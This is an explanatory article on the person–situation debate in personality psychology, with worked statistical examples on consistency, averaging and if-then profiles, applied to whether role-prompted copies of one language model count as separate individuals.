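# The person–situation debate and role-prompted language models

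## The dispute over traits and situations, and why it is applied to language models

The person–situation debate is a dispute in personality psychology over how much of people's behavior comes from their lasting characteristics and how much from their circumstances. Roberts and Yoon (2022) give a similar definition in a review of the field. The debate ran from the late 1920s into the 1980s, and by the end most personality psychologists explained behavior using both. In 2026, several research groups applied the debate to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Users now tell one such program to be many different characters, and it is unclear whether doing so creates many individuals.

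Suppose a company runs fifty copies of one language model and tells each copy that it has a different job, such as auditor, engineer or critic. The auditor copy flags missing receipts, and the critic copy finds fault with the engineer copy's plan. To a manager who reads the transcripts, the copies seem like fifty colleagues. They could be fifty individuals, or they could be one individual in fifty situations, the way one accountant is strict at work and easygoing at a barbecue. So if thirty of the copies approve a plan, the manager may have thirty separate opinions or the same opinion repeated thirty times.

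Engineers already build systems of this kind. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) uses five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a task) to turn a single model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, into five candidate "agents", and a router assigns tasks to them as if they were five workers. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes a system for simulating populations that holds 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every living person. Companies and researchers use simulated people like these to test surveys and messages before trying them on real people.

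Some evidence suggests that adding roles is not equivalent to adding models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares groups of agents that generate ideas together, and measures the effective number of different ideas in a set. Groups that mixed three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude) averaged 3.40, compared with 2.87 for groups using only GPT-5.1 and about 2.75 for groups using only DeepSeek-V3. Variety of ideas is very different from individuality, and the three models may differ in skill as well as in outlook. Still, a company that wants fifty points of view has reason to check whether giving one model fifty job titles will provide them.

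### The dispute in outline

A trait is a tendency that distinguishes one person from others and recurs over time and across situations. Flinching at a loud bang isn't a trait because everyone does it, and a single outburst doesn't make a person hot-tempered. Gordon Allport, the American psychologist whose 1937 book put traits at the center of the field, described them as "consistent and stable modes of an individual's adjustment to his environment" (quoted in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*). According to *If Gordon Allport was right*, he also held that personality depends on the situation and that one person can be introverted and extraverted under different circumstances.

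Psychologists have used the word "trait" in two senses, which Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls the summary view and the dispositional view. On the summary view, "friendly" is a label for friendly acts already observed, and it neither explains nor predicts behavior. On the dispositional view, friendliness is a latent tendency inside the person that produces friendly acts in the right situation, and it may be there even in someone who has had no chance to show it. Anyone who has read enough of a language model's answers can call it cautious in the summary sense, but the dispositional sense involves a further claim about what the model would do in cases nobody has tried.

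A state is how an individual behaves or feels on one occasion, described on the same scale as a trait. In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) measured the states of 54 employees of an Italian research center. Three times a day, the employees answered a short survey with questions such as "During the last half hour, how enthusiastic have you been?" on a seven-point scale. An ordinary personality questionnaire has much the same items, but they are about how a person is in general rather than during the last half hour.

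A situation is the set of circumstances a person faces on an occasion, such as the task, the setting and the other people present. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work in which these circumstances are "outside the person", though the person may perceive and interpret them. Two commuters in the same traffic jam face the same circumstances, even if one feels trapped and the other enjoys the music. A social role is a position a person occupies, such as parent or guard, with the expectations attached to it. Harry and Feng use a related idea from economics, in which a person has several identities (employee, parent, friend), each with its own norms, and the situation determines which one is active.

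Krahe reports that psychologists usually date the dispute from Hartshorne and May's 1928 study of schoolchildren's honesty and Allport's 1937 criticism of it. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) argued that behavior changes too much from one situation to the next for broad traits to be of much use. The position that the situation is the main determinant of behavior became known as situationism. Through the 1970s and 1980s, Kenneth Bowers criticized the logic of situationism, Seymour Epstein defended traits, and Mischel and Philip Peake published new data that drew a string of replies. In the same period, David Magnusson and Norman Endler argued for interactionism, the view that personality is found in how each individual responds to different situations. Later accounts that combine both sides include the one Mischel and Yuichi Shoda published in 1995 and William Fleeson's,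 which treats a trait as a whole distribution of states.

Sources from different times disagree about whether the debate is over. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, wrote that it had ended as a serious scientific conversation decades earlier. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* describes it as continuing within the field, though less openly.

### What two copies of a model share

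A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, but the input changes from one use to the next. The input consists of the standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. The program uses the weights and the input to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce different answers.

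A copy is one running instance of a model. It has the same weights as every other instance but receives its own input. The auditor copy has no access to what the engineer copy has worked out unless someone passes it along as text.

A role prompt is text, usually short, that assigns a model an occupation, a personality or an identity. It is part of the model's input and does not change its weights. The examples in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) include "You are a rigorous mathematician", "You are a skeptical analyst", "You are an optimistic encourager" and the nearly empty "You are Role 1".

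A trained model's default character is how it behaves when no role is assigned. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text by many different people, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This further training gives it a recognizable manner, such as being polite and quick to add caveats. *Stable Personas* (2026), in which models played people with more or fewer signs of ADHD, included a condition with no persona instruction. In that condition, the models' answers to the ADHD questionnaire averaged 14.70, an intermediate score. A questionnaire score is weak evidence of character, but models' behavior can still be measured this way when they have no role.

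So two runs can differ by chance, by prompt or by weights. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) includes all three kinds of difference. In one arrangement, the calls to the model shared a prompt and differed mainly in their random draws. In another, the calls had the roles of analyst, critic and calibrator. In the third, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights for each specialist, so the specialists no longer ran on the same model. The company's fifty copies differ by prompt and by chance, but their weights are identical.

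### Correlation, variance and their relatives

Most of the evidence on people and on models comes as one of four statistics.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose four guests talk for 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes at a party, and the next day they talk for 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes at a seminar. The correlation is +1 because each guest has kept the same place relative to the others, even though everybody talked far less. If the seminar figures are 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation drops to .60. If they are 2, 4, 1 and 3, it is zero, and the party figures don't help predict the seminar figures. When the scores come from two different situations, as here, the correlation measures cross-situational consistency. When they come from the same situation on two dates, it measures temporal stability.

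Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average of the squared distances between each score and the set's average. In the following example, an observer has rated how talkative two people are in two situations.

| | Party | Seminar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The four ratings lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the overall average of 4. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 5.

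A variance share is the fraction of that 5 that comes from one source. Ann's and Ben's averages, 5 and 3, have a variance of 1, so persons account for 20 percent. The averages for the party and the seminar, 6 and 2, have a variance of 4, so situations account for 80 percent. Yet Ann talks more than Ben in both places. Situations can therefore account for most of the variance while the order of the people stays the same, and the two sides can talk past each other when one quotes correlations and the other quotes variance shares. Swapping the two seminar ratings gives Ann 1 and Ben 3. Both people then average 4, so the share for persons falls to zero, while situations still account for 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is person-by-situation interaction, which is variation that arises because Ann and Ben respond differently to the same change of situation.

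The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between individuals rather than within them. If a researcher follows a hundred people for some weeks, and their long-run averages have a variance of 1 while each person's ratings vary around that person's average with a variance of 4, the ICC is 1 divided by 5, or .20. The within-person variance of 4 includes everything that makes a person differ from one occasion to another, including chance. Bauditz and colleagues cite ICCs of .18 to .33 for people's momentary states on five widely used personality traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) objects that research on personas for language models has tacitly assumed an ICC near 1, as if a person's psychological profile determined their behavior on every occasion.

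The researcher has to decide who counts as an individual before applying any of these formulas. Suppose the company's fifty copies each do a hundred tasks, the averages for the fifty roles have a variance of 4, and scores within a role have a variance of 1. Two analysts can calculate correctly from these scores and still disagree if one treats each role as a person and the other treats it as a situation. The first reports an ICC of .80 and concludes that the copies have stronger personalities than any human sample shows. The second reports one individual whose behavior changes enormously with its situation.

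### What the comparison has to settle

Funder organizes the study of personality around Kurt Lewin's formula B = f(P, S), in which behavior is a function of the person and the situation. To apply it to a language model, a researcher has to decide what P and S stand for.

A role prompt resembles a situation in that it lies outside the model's weights and a user can replace it in a second. But a prompt such as "You are an optimistic encourager" names a disposition, which psychologists normally attribute to the person. The template in *PTCBENCH* (2026) deliberately separates disposition from situation, with one field for an "internal personality configuration" and another for an external scenario that describes a place and a life event. Both fields reach the model as text in the same input, so the distinction between internal and external is the researchers' own. Only experiments can show whether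 the model's behavior follows that distinction, and a role prompt could correspond to several things in human life besides a situation.

For the purposes of this debate, a model under a role prompt would be like a person if it had tendencies that set it apart from other models and recurred whatever role it played. It would not need feelings or a biography. Researchers do not yet agree on where to look for these tendencies. In Harry and Feng's framework, the person is a set of stable attributes such as age, habits and values, which the system stores and supplies to the model along with each situation. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) places the person inside the model, as an internal representation that researchers can strengthen or weaken to shift the model's behavior toward or away from a trait. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) builds on Lewin's view that person and situation interact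 to produce behavior, and looks for "persona neurons" that vary with the situation. The person could also be the model's weights as a whole. Of these candidates, only the weights would automatically make the company's fifty copies a single individual.

The two answers need not agree. A role prompt might change a model's behavior much as a change of situation changes a person's, yet no recognizable individual might persist across the company's fifty roles.

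## How consistent people are from one situation to another

Psychologists have used the word "consistency" for four different things, and they have often cited evidence about one to argue about another. The table below uses invented data to show how many minutes late four students arrive for a job interview, a lecture and a party.

| | Job interview | Lecture | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 20 |
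| Dev | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Elsa | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Finn | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 2.5 | 7 | 35 |

Each student's absolute behavior varies from one situation to another. Carla, the most punctual of the four, is 20 minutes late for the party, while Finn, the least punctual, is only 4 minutes late for the interview. But Carla arrives first and Finn last in every column, and the gaps between the students stay in the same proportions. The correlation between any two columns is therefore exactly +1, which means that cross-situational consistency is perfect.

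Now suppose the students arrive at the party 40, 20, 50 and 30 minutes late instead. The average is still 35 minutes, so the party affects the group as much as before, but the correlation between the party and the interview is zero. If they arrive this late at every party for a year, temporal stability at parties is perfect, even though a student's lateness at parties doesn't predict that student's lateness for interviews. Each student also has a recognizable pattern. Carla, for example, is on time for anything to do with work but late for social events. Psychologists later called such a pattern an if-then profile, and it can persist for years in someone whose cross-situational consistency looks poor.

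Most of the dispute was about the correlation between columns. (Researchers have since calculated it for language models too, with models as the rows and tasks as the columns.)

### Honesty in schoolchildren and the .30 ceiling

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of getting caught. In one test, the children answered a set of questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, then returned the papers with a key so that the children could grade themselves. Any changed answer counted as cheating. In another test, children had to mark the insides of small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a very good score meant the child had peeped. Other tests took place at home, in athletic contests and in party games, and one let children pocket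 coins from a puzzle box.

Hartshorne and May then correlated the children's honesty in one situation with their honesty in another. The typical correlation was about .20, so a child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than the others to take the coins. In their 1928 book, they concluded that honesty is not a single trait and that children learn separate habits for particular situations.

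That conclusion doesn't depend on how many children cheat in each situation. Time magazine reported on another series of tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. Only 3 percent of the pupils cheated when teachers watched them closely, and more did when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. But the most honest pupils under supervision could still have been the most honest without it, just as Carla remains the most punctual of her friends on a day when everybody is late.

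There are two better reasons to be cautious about the .20 correlation. First, Allport objected in 1937 that low correlations show only that children are not all consistent in the same way. One child may cheat to please a teacher and another to impress friends, and each may be predictable to someone who knows the motive. Second, a single short test is a poor measure of any child. Whether a child peeps on a given afternoon can easily depend on chance, and this randomness brings correlations closer to zero.

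Forty years later, Walter Mischel reviewed research on many other characteristics and found similar figures. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he coined the term "personality coefficient" for a correlation between .20 and .30. He wrote that researchers persistently found correlations of this size when they compared almost any characteristic measured by a questionnaire with almost anything measured in another way. Richard Nisbett, a social psychologist, raised the upper limit to .40 in 1980.

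Mischel's claim was narrower than later retellings of it. Funder points out that Mischel limited it to comparisons between a questionnaire and something else, and acknowledged that two questionnaires often correlate much more highly. Mischel also noted that there were few data to test the claim and that intelligence might be an exception. In a later retrospective, he said he had concluded that researchers had "been looking in the wrong places." Since Hartshorne and May, they had assumed that a coherent personality would produce a stable ranking of individuals, and he thought this assumption was mistaken.

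### Epstein's reply: average over many occasions

Seymour Epstein answered in 1979 that psychologists should not have expected to predict single acts well. In four studies, he repeatedly took the same measurements from people, including daily reports of their feelings and behavior. Measurements from one day usually predicted those from another day poorly. When he compared each person's average over odd-numbered days with their average over even-numbered days, the correlations rose as he included more days, reaching about .80 or more for many measures.

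Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, explain why averaging works. Many passing influences, such as a bad night's sleep or a missed bus, affect a single response, but they tend to cancel out over many occasions. The W. W. Norton chapter compares this to students measuring a distance by laying meter sticks end to end. The students sometimes leave a gap and sometimes overlap the sticks, but over a long distance these mistakes mostly cancel out.

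Charles Spearman and William Brown had each published a formula for the size of this effect in 1910. If single observations correlate r with each other, the correlation between two averages of k observations each is

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula assumes that every observation is the sum of a person's own steady level and an independent disturbance. If the observations have a variance of 1 and two observations of the same people correlate r, then people's steady levels have a variance of r and the disturbances have a variance of 1 − r. Averaging k observations doesn't change the steady levels, but it reduces the variance of the disturbances to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is their shared variance divided by the total variance of each, or r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula above.

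With Hartshorne and May's correlation of .20 and twenty occasions, the numerator is 20 × .20 = 4 and the denominator is 1 + 19 × .20 = 4.8, so the correlation becomes 4 / 4.8 = .83.

| Occasions averaged | Correlation between two such averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 |
| 10 | .71 |
| 20 | .83 |
| 50 | .93 |

The gain applies only to averages. On the same assumptions, a person's average over twenty occasions correlates just .41 with what that person does on the next one. Even an endless record would raise this only to .45, the square root of .20. A manager with twenty weeks of Finn's arrival times can forecast Finn's average over the next twenty weeks fairly well and still have little idea when he will arrive next Tuesday. Epstein's reply therefore leaves Mischel's figures for single acts unchanged but challenges the inference from them that broad traits don't exist.

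Epstein believed that broad, stable traits are compatible with situations that "often exert a strong influence on behavior" (quoted in Keller, Yanagida and colleagues, 2025, *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*). Keller and colleagues also collect newer studies that compare people's averaged momentary reports with their answers to a trait questionnaire. One study found correlations of .37 to .55 for personality. Another found correlations of .53 to .70 between students' momentary reports of good and bad moods on vacation and what they remembered later.

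Most of those figures are above Mischel's ceiling, but they don't directly refute his claim, which was about how questionnaires compare with other kinds of measures. Here, both measurements are people's descriptions of themselves. A student who likes to think of herself as cheerful may describe herself that way both times.

### Mischel and Peake's answer

Mischel and Philip Peake accepted that averaging makes measurements more reliable, but objected that Epstein had mostly averaged over time. If a researcher watches people in the same kind of situation for a month, a high correlation between their behavior on odd and even days shows that the behavior is stable over time, which Mischel had not disputed. Even that stability may come from people's circumstances rather than their personalities. Someone who is late for work every Monday may be disorganized, or may depend on a bus that runs late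 every Monday.

In a study published in 1982, Mischel and Peake measured conscientiousness in 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota through 19 kinds of everyday behavior, such as attending lectures, handing in assignments on time, keeping appointments and keeping a neat room. They observed the behavior repeatedly and averaged over occasions, as Epstein recommended. Averaging raised the typical correlation within one kind of behavior from about .29 to about .65, but between different kinds of behavior it rose only from about .08 to .13. So a student's attendance one month predicted their attendance the next month fairly well, but barely predicted how neat their room was.

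Averaging over many occasions can bring the correlation within one kind of situation close to 1, while the correlation between two kinds of situation stays low. Suppose lateness for one lecture correlates .30 with lateness for another lecture, and .10 with lateness for an appointment with a friend. If a researcher averages each student's lateness over twenty lectures and twenty appointments, the correlation between one set of twenty lectures and another rises to .90, but the correlation between lectures and appointments rises only to .30. More repetitions could not raise the second correlation above .33 (.10 divided by .30), because only a third of the steady differences between students at lectures carry over to appointments. Averaging removes chance variation, but it doesn't remove consistent differences in how a student treats lectures and friends.

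Epstein's supporters could also average over different situations. If twenty situations correlate .10 with each other, their average has a Spearman–Brown reliability of .69. In Mischel and Peake's own data, nineteen kinds of behavior correlate .13 on average, so by the same formula a combined conscientiousness score has a reliability of about .74. Mischel and Peake saw very little consistency in these data, but the data still give a fairly dependable ranking of the students, provided that the ranking combines all nineteen kinds of behavior.

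Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) defend this kind of averaging in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. A questionnaire that measured extraversion only by attendance at large parties would have shown a collapse during the COVID-19 pandemic, and one that measured it only by use of social media would show a large rise over two decades. Researchers who use a scale with both kinds of item are less likely to mistake a change in circumstances for a change in people. Their example is about population averages, but the same reasoning applies to comparing individuals who live in different circumstances.

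Whether such a score is useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The W. W. Norton chapter argues that a person choosing a roommate or an employee mostly cares how the other person will behave in general. A broad average is the right tool for that. But a professor who wants to know which students will hand in Friday's essay would do much better with a record of their earlier essays than with a score for general conscientiousness.

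The professor's case suggests giving up broad traits and keeping narrow ones, such as punctuality with essays. Funder warns that this has no natural stopping point. In his example, Mary is dominant at work but not at home. At home, she goes along with her husband about dinner but not about money, so describing her takes a separate trait for each. Every split improves prediction but explains less. Eventually, we are left saying that Mary dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings, which explains nothing. A broad trait at least allows risky predictions. If someone with many friends is extraverted, that person should also be energetic and like loud music, which could turn out to be false.

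Allik and colleagues go further and compare denying general conscientiousness to replacing the law of gravity with separate local laws for different materials and shapes. They argue that a feather falls more slowly than a tennis ball because of air resistance, and nobody concludes from this that there are two kinds of gravity. The comparison depends on much of what Mischel and Peake disputed. Physicists can remove the air and see that the two objects fall together, but nobody has been able to remove a student's circumstances to see what conscientiousness is left.

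Mischel and Peake also tried to explain why people are so sure their friends have traits. Carleton students who considered themselves consistent in conscientiousness were steadier over time than those who considered themselves variable, at least in the behaviors that students thought most typical of a conscientious person. But they were no more consistent from one kind of behavior to another. Mischel and Peake concluded that people mistake stability over time for consistency across situations. If so, a friend who says "Elsa is always late" may have seen her come late to the same café many times but never seen her at work.

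The .13 comes from one college and one trait. Diener and Larsen thought at the time that there had been too little research on cross-situational consistency, particularly in natural settings. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, expressive behavior, such as how loudly people talk and how much they gesture, tends to be more consistent across situations than behavior aimed at a goal. Handing in an essay and tidying a room serve different goals, so conscientiousness may have been an especially hard test of consistency.

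### How large the effects of situations are

Other defenders of traits accepted the correlations of .30 to .40 but questioned whether they were small. Situationists had inferred that situations matter more because traits predict little. But a trait that correlates .30 with behavior accounts for 9 percent of the variance (.30 squared), and researchers can't credit the other 91 percent to the situation without separate evidence. Some of it is measurement error or chance, and some comes from characteristics that nobody measured.

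Social psychologists could cite famous experiments as evidence, but they usually reported whether a difference between groups was statistically significant. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference, so the results could not be compared directly with a personality correlation. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer went back to the original data of several classic experiments and converted the results into correlations.

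In one experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who had been told they were late. In another experiment, Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and hear what sounded like one of the speakers having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

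Stanley Milgram's participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a man who failed to learn word pairs. About 65 percent went on to the highest voltage when the man was in another room, but only 30 percent did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Obedience also fell to around 20 percent when the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone. Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was interesting. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

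| Experiment | What the experimenters varied | Behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith | Payment | Attitude change | −.36 |
| Darley and Batson | Hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Darley and Latané | Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Milgram | Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Milgram | Closeness of the authority | Obedience | .36 |

The signs show only the direction of the effect, so −.39 means people in more of a hurry helped less. All five figures are close to the ceiling that critics used to argue against traits. They may seem low for such dramatic results because a correlation also reflects everyone who went against the trend, such as the seminary students who had plenty of time and walked past anyway.

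Also, these experiments became famous because their results were so striking. F. D. Richard, Charles Bond and Juli Stokes-Zoota (2003) compiled a century of social psychology, covering more than 25,000 studies of about 8 million people, and found a typical correlation of .21. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, about two-thirds of social-psychological experiments fall between .06 and .36. Even .21 may be too high, since journals have tended to publish experiments that worked. In a large 2015 replication project, discussed on the blog Replication Index, researchers reproduced only a quarter of the social psychology experiments they tried. Personality studies have appeared in the same journals, though, so their correlations may be inflated too.

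The comparison is a good answer to people who dismiss traits because a correlation of .30 is small, since by the same standard they would have to dismiss Milgram's results. It is a much weaker measure of how much situations control ordinary life. Baumeister (2020), in *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?*, argues that experiments are excellent for testing whether one thing causes another but mostly useless for estimating how strong the effect is in normal life. He writes that laboratory effects are often artificially large because experimenters arrange the situation to capture one effect and screen out everything else.

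The size of an experimental effect also depends on how far apart the experimenters set their conditions. If Darley and Batson had made their hurried students five minutes late or an hour late, they would probably have found different correlations. Personality researchers have to take the differences between people as they find them. So the similar numbers in the two literatures don't establish that persons and situations are equally important. A researcher would need to sample the situations people actually meet to compare their importance.

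### What a correlation of .30 predicts

The usual way to put a correlation in everyday terms comes from Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin. They imagine that half of all people score high on the trait and half score low, and that half show the behavior and half don't. With a correlation of r, the proportion who show the behavior is .50 + r/2 among high scorers and .50 − r/2 among low scorers. For a correlation of .30, that means 65 and 35 percent, so a yes-or-no prediction is right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a correlation of .40, it is right 70 percent of the time.

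Funder and Ozer (2019) write in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that researchers' interpretations of effect sizes are often misleading or completely wrong. The 65 percent figure needs careful interpretation too, because it applies when the trait and the behavior are each divided into two equal halves and those halves correlate .30. Most trait scores and many behaviors are matters of degree. If both follow a bell curve and correlate .30, the student with the higher punctuality score will be the more punctual of any two about 60 percent of the time. With a correlation of .40, the figure is 63 percent.

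Knowing a trait score improves a forecast for one individual even less. Suppose Finn scores two standard deviations below average on punctuality. The best forecast is his score multiplied by the correlation of 0.3, which puts him 0.6 standard deviations below average on a given occasion. The typical error of such forecasts is still 95 percent of what it would be if the forecaster predicted that everyone would be average.

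Yet Funder cites an argument by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener that correlations in this range are about as high as one could expect from any single trait when behavior has many causes. If ten independent causes contribute equally to a behavior, each correlates with it at 1 divided by the square root of 10, or .32, even if the researcher measures all ten perfectly and chance plays no part. With four such causes, each would correlate at .50. Real causes are neither equal nor independent, so these figures give only a rough idea of the limit.

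Small advantages also add up when someone makes many decisions. A company that trains a thousand new employees can save a lot of money with a test that correlates .40 with later performance, and some real tests do about this well. The company will still be wrong about many of the people it hires. If it had to decide about Finn alone, it would learn more from a few months of his attendance records at a similar job than from the test.

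## How traits and situations came to be combined

By the mid-1980s, both sides largely accepted that traits predict single acts poorly and long-run averages well, and that people's rank order shifts from one kind of situation to another. Psychologists still had to explain what a personality is, given these findings. William Fleeson defined a trait as the full distribution of a person's behavior over time. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked instead at which situations bring out which behavior in a given person.

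### A trait as a distribution of states

Fleeson used experience sampling, in which people report on themselves several times a day as they go about their lives. As Fleeson describes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and repeatedly rate their current behavior from 1 to 7 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. These five traits are a version of the "Big Five", the most widely used set of broad personality traits. Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Stable, Really?* that immediate reports reduce errors of memory. Someone who looks back on Friday at how talkative they were all week may mostly remember a party they went to.

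After two weeks of five reports a day, the researcher has 70 ratings of a participant's extraversion. Counting how often each rating occurs gives a distribution of states. If nearly all the ratings are 4s and 5s, "moderately extraverted" is a good description of how the person acts. If they are spread evenly from 1 to 7, the average is still moderate, but it describes very little of what the person does.

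*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (Fleeson, 2001) reported three studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical participant regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. A typical person's ratings of their behavior varied more around their own average than the averages varied between people. These ratings also varied as much as ratings of happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing moods.

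Gori and colleagues found the same thing in two American students, whom they call Bob and Alice. A handheld computer prompted each student about twice an hour for a week to rate their personality and mood on a sliding scale from 1 to 100. The gap between the highest and lowest rating on a personality item averaged 57.5 points for Bob and 64.4 for Alice. Both students' personality ratings varied slightly more than their mood ratings. Two students are too few to show what is typical, and some of the variation on a single item comes from careless ratings.

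In a study by Gundogdu and colleagues, Italian office workers' reports of their own personality changed within hours. The researchers classed each report as high or low, depending on whether it reached the median for the whole group. Of 1,878 pairs of consecutive extraversion reports, made three hours apart on the same day, 43 percent switched between high and low. About 47 percent would have switched if the earlier report had carried no information about the later one. The full ratings may have been steadier, because a high-low split discards detail. Infrared badges recorded who met whom, and some of the changes followed these meetings. For example, employees tended to become more agreeable after time with agreeable colleagues.

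When Fleeson averaged each person's ratings over a week, the averages from two different weeks correlated about .9. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if single reports correlate .20, averages of 35 reports (five a day for a week) should correlate .90. Fleeson concluded that both sides were right, the situationists about what a person does at a given moment and the trait psychologists about how a person acts on average.

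That settlement doesn't resolve Mischel and Peake's objection that stability over time may come from stable circumstances. A bartender will be talkative week after week and a night guard will be quiet, even if the two would behave identically in the same job. So a correlation of .9 shows that people are very stable in their usual circumstances, but not how much of that stability would remain if their circumstances changed.

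Fleeson's account also uses the spread of a person's ratings, which averaging discards. Two people can both average 4, one by staying between 3 and 5 and the other by ranging from 1 to 7. In the 2001 studies, how much a person varied was itself a stable characteristic. Diener and Larsen had similarly found, in a sample of 42 people, that those whose feelings were unusually consistent between two situations were usually consistent between others as well. Fleeson could partly explain the differences in spread for extraversion. Most people's extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of other people present, and those who reacted most strongly to these cues had the widest spread.

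A distribution still only describes behavior. Saying that Ann often acts extraverted because her distribution sits high on the scale is circular. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) therefore divide a trait into a descriptive part, which is the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, which is the set of social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states. These mechanisms include goals, beliefs and ways of reading a situation. Ann may talk a lot at parties because she sees strangers as possible friends and wants to meet them, and say little at a seminar because it gives her no chance to meet anyone. This explanation avoids circularity only if researchers can measure her goals separately from how much she talks.

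According to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, there is wide support for the idea that averaged states agree closely with trait questionnaires, but psychologists still disagree about what the averages measure. Katherine Finnigan and Simine Vazire, for instance, tested whether weeks of momentary reports would predict how a person's acquaintances described them. The reports added little to the prediction from a single questionnaire.

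### If-then profiles

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) thought personality psychologists were wrong to treat a person's variation across situations as error and average it away. They compared this averaging to the study of climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn what makes the weather change and would be poor at forecasting tomorrow's.

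In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) describes two people with the same average level of aggression. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward those with power over him, while the other does the reverse. Their averages don't show this difference, but if-then profiles do. For the first person, the profile would read: if he is with a subordinate, then he is aggressive; if he is with his boss, then he is friendly.

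Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright used a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems to test whether real people have stable profiles. (Theodore Newcomb had also used a camp in the 1920s. He recorded how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations, and found an average correlation between situations of about .14.) Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how often the child was verbally aggressive, complied, whined or spoke kindly, and what had happened just before each time.

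The researchers first had to decide what counted as one situation. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But a child can be teased in either setting, and the teasing may matter much more than the setting. So the researchers asked children and staff to describe other campers and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features came up most: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used these features to choose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, an adult warning the child, an adult punishing the child with time out, a peer making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise.

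Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers removed this shared effect by scoring each child against the other campers in the same situation. A score of 0 meant average aggression for that situation, and +1 meant one standard deviation above average. Each child then had five scores from each half of the observations. If a child differed from the others only in general aggressiveness, the variation among the five scores would be due to chance, and the two halves would correlate zero on average.

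They correlated well above zero for some behaviors:

| Behavior | All five situations | Only the three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Kind or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other campers when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. This child's profile had a correlation of .89 between the two halves of the observations. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with other campers, when a peer made a friendly approach. This child's profile was less stable, with a correlation of .49.

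The right-hand column is a harder test because it excludes the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant encounters. A profile can then be stable only if a child responds differently to, say, a peer's teasing and an adult's warning. The profiles for aggression and compliance were stable by this test, while the figures for whining and kind talk were too low to rule out chance.

These are averages of correlations, each based on only three or five points, so they are better evidence about the group than about any one child. The children were also at the camp because of problems with aggression and self-control, and may have had sharper profiles than most. The observers coded only the kind of encounter. If Child 28's cabin mates usually made friendly approaches just before playing a trick, the stable pattern would be partly due to the cabin mates' behavior.

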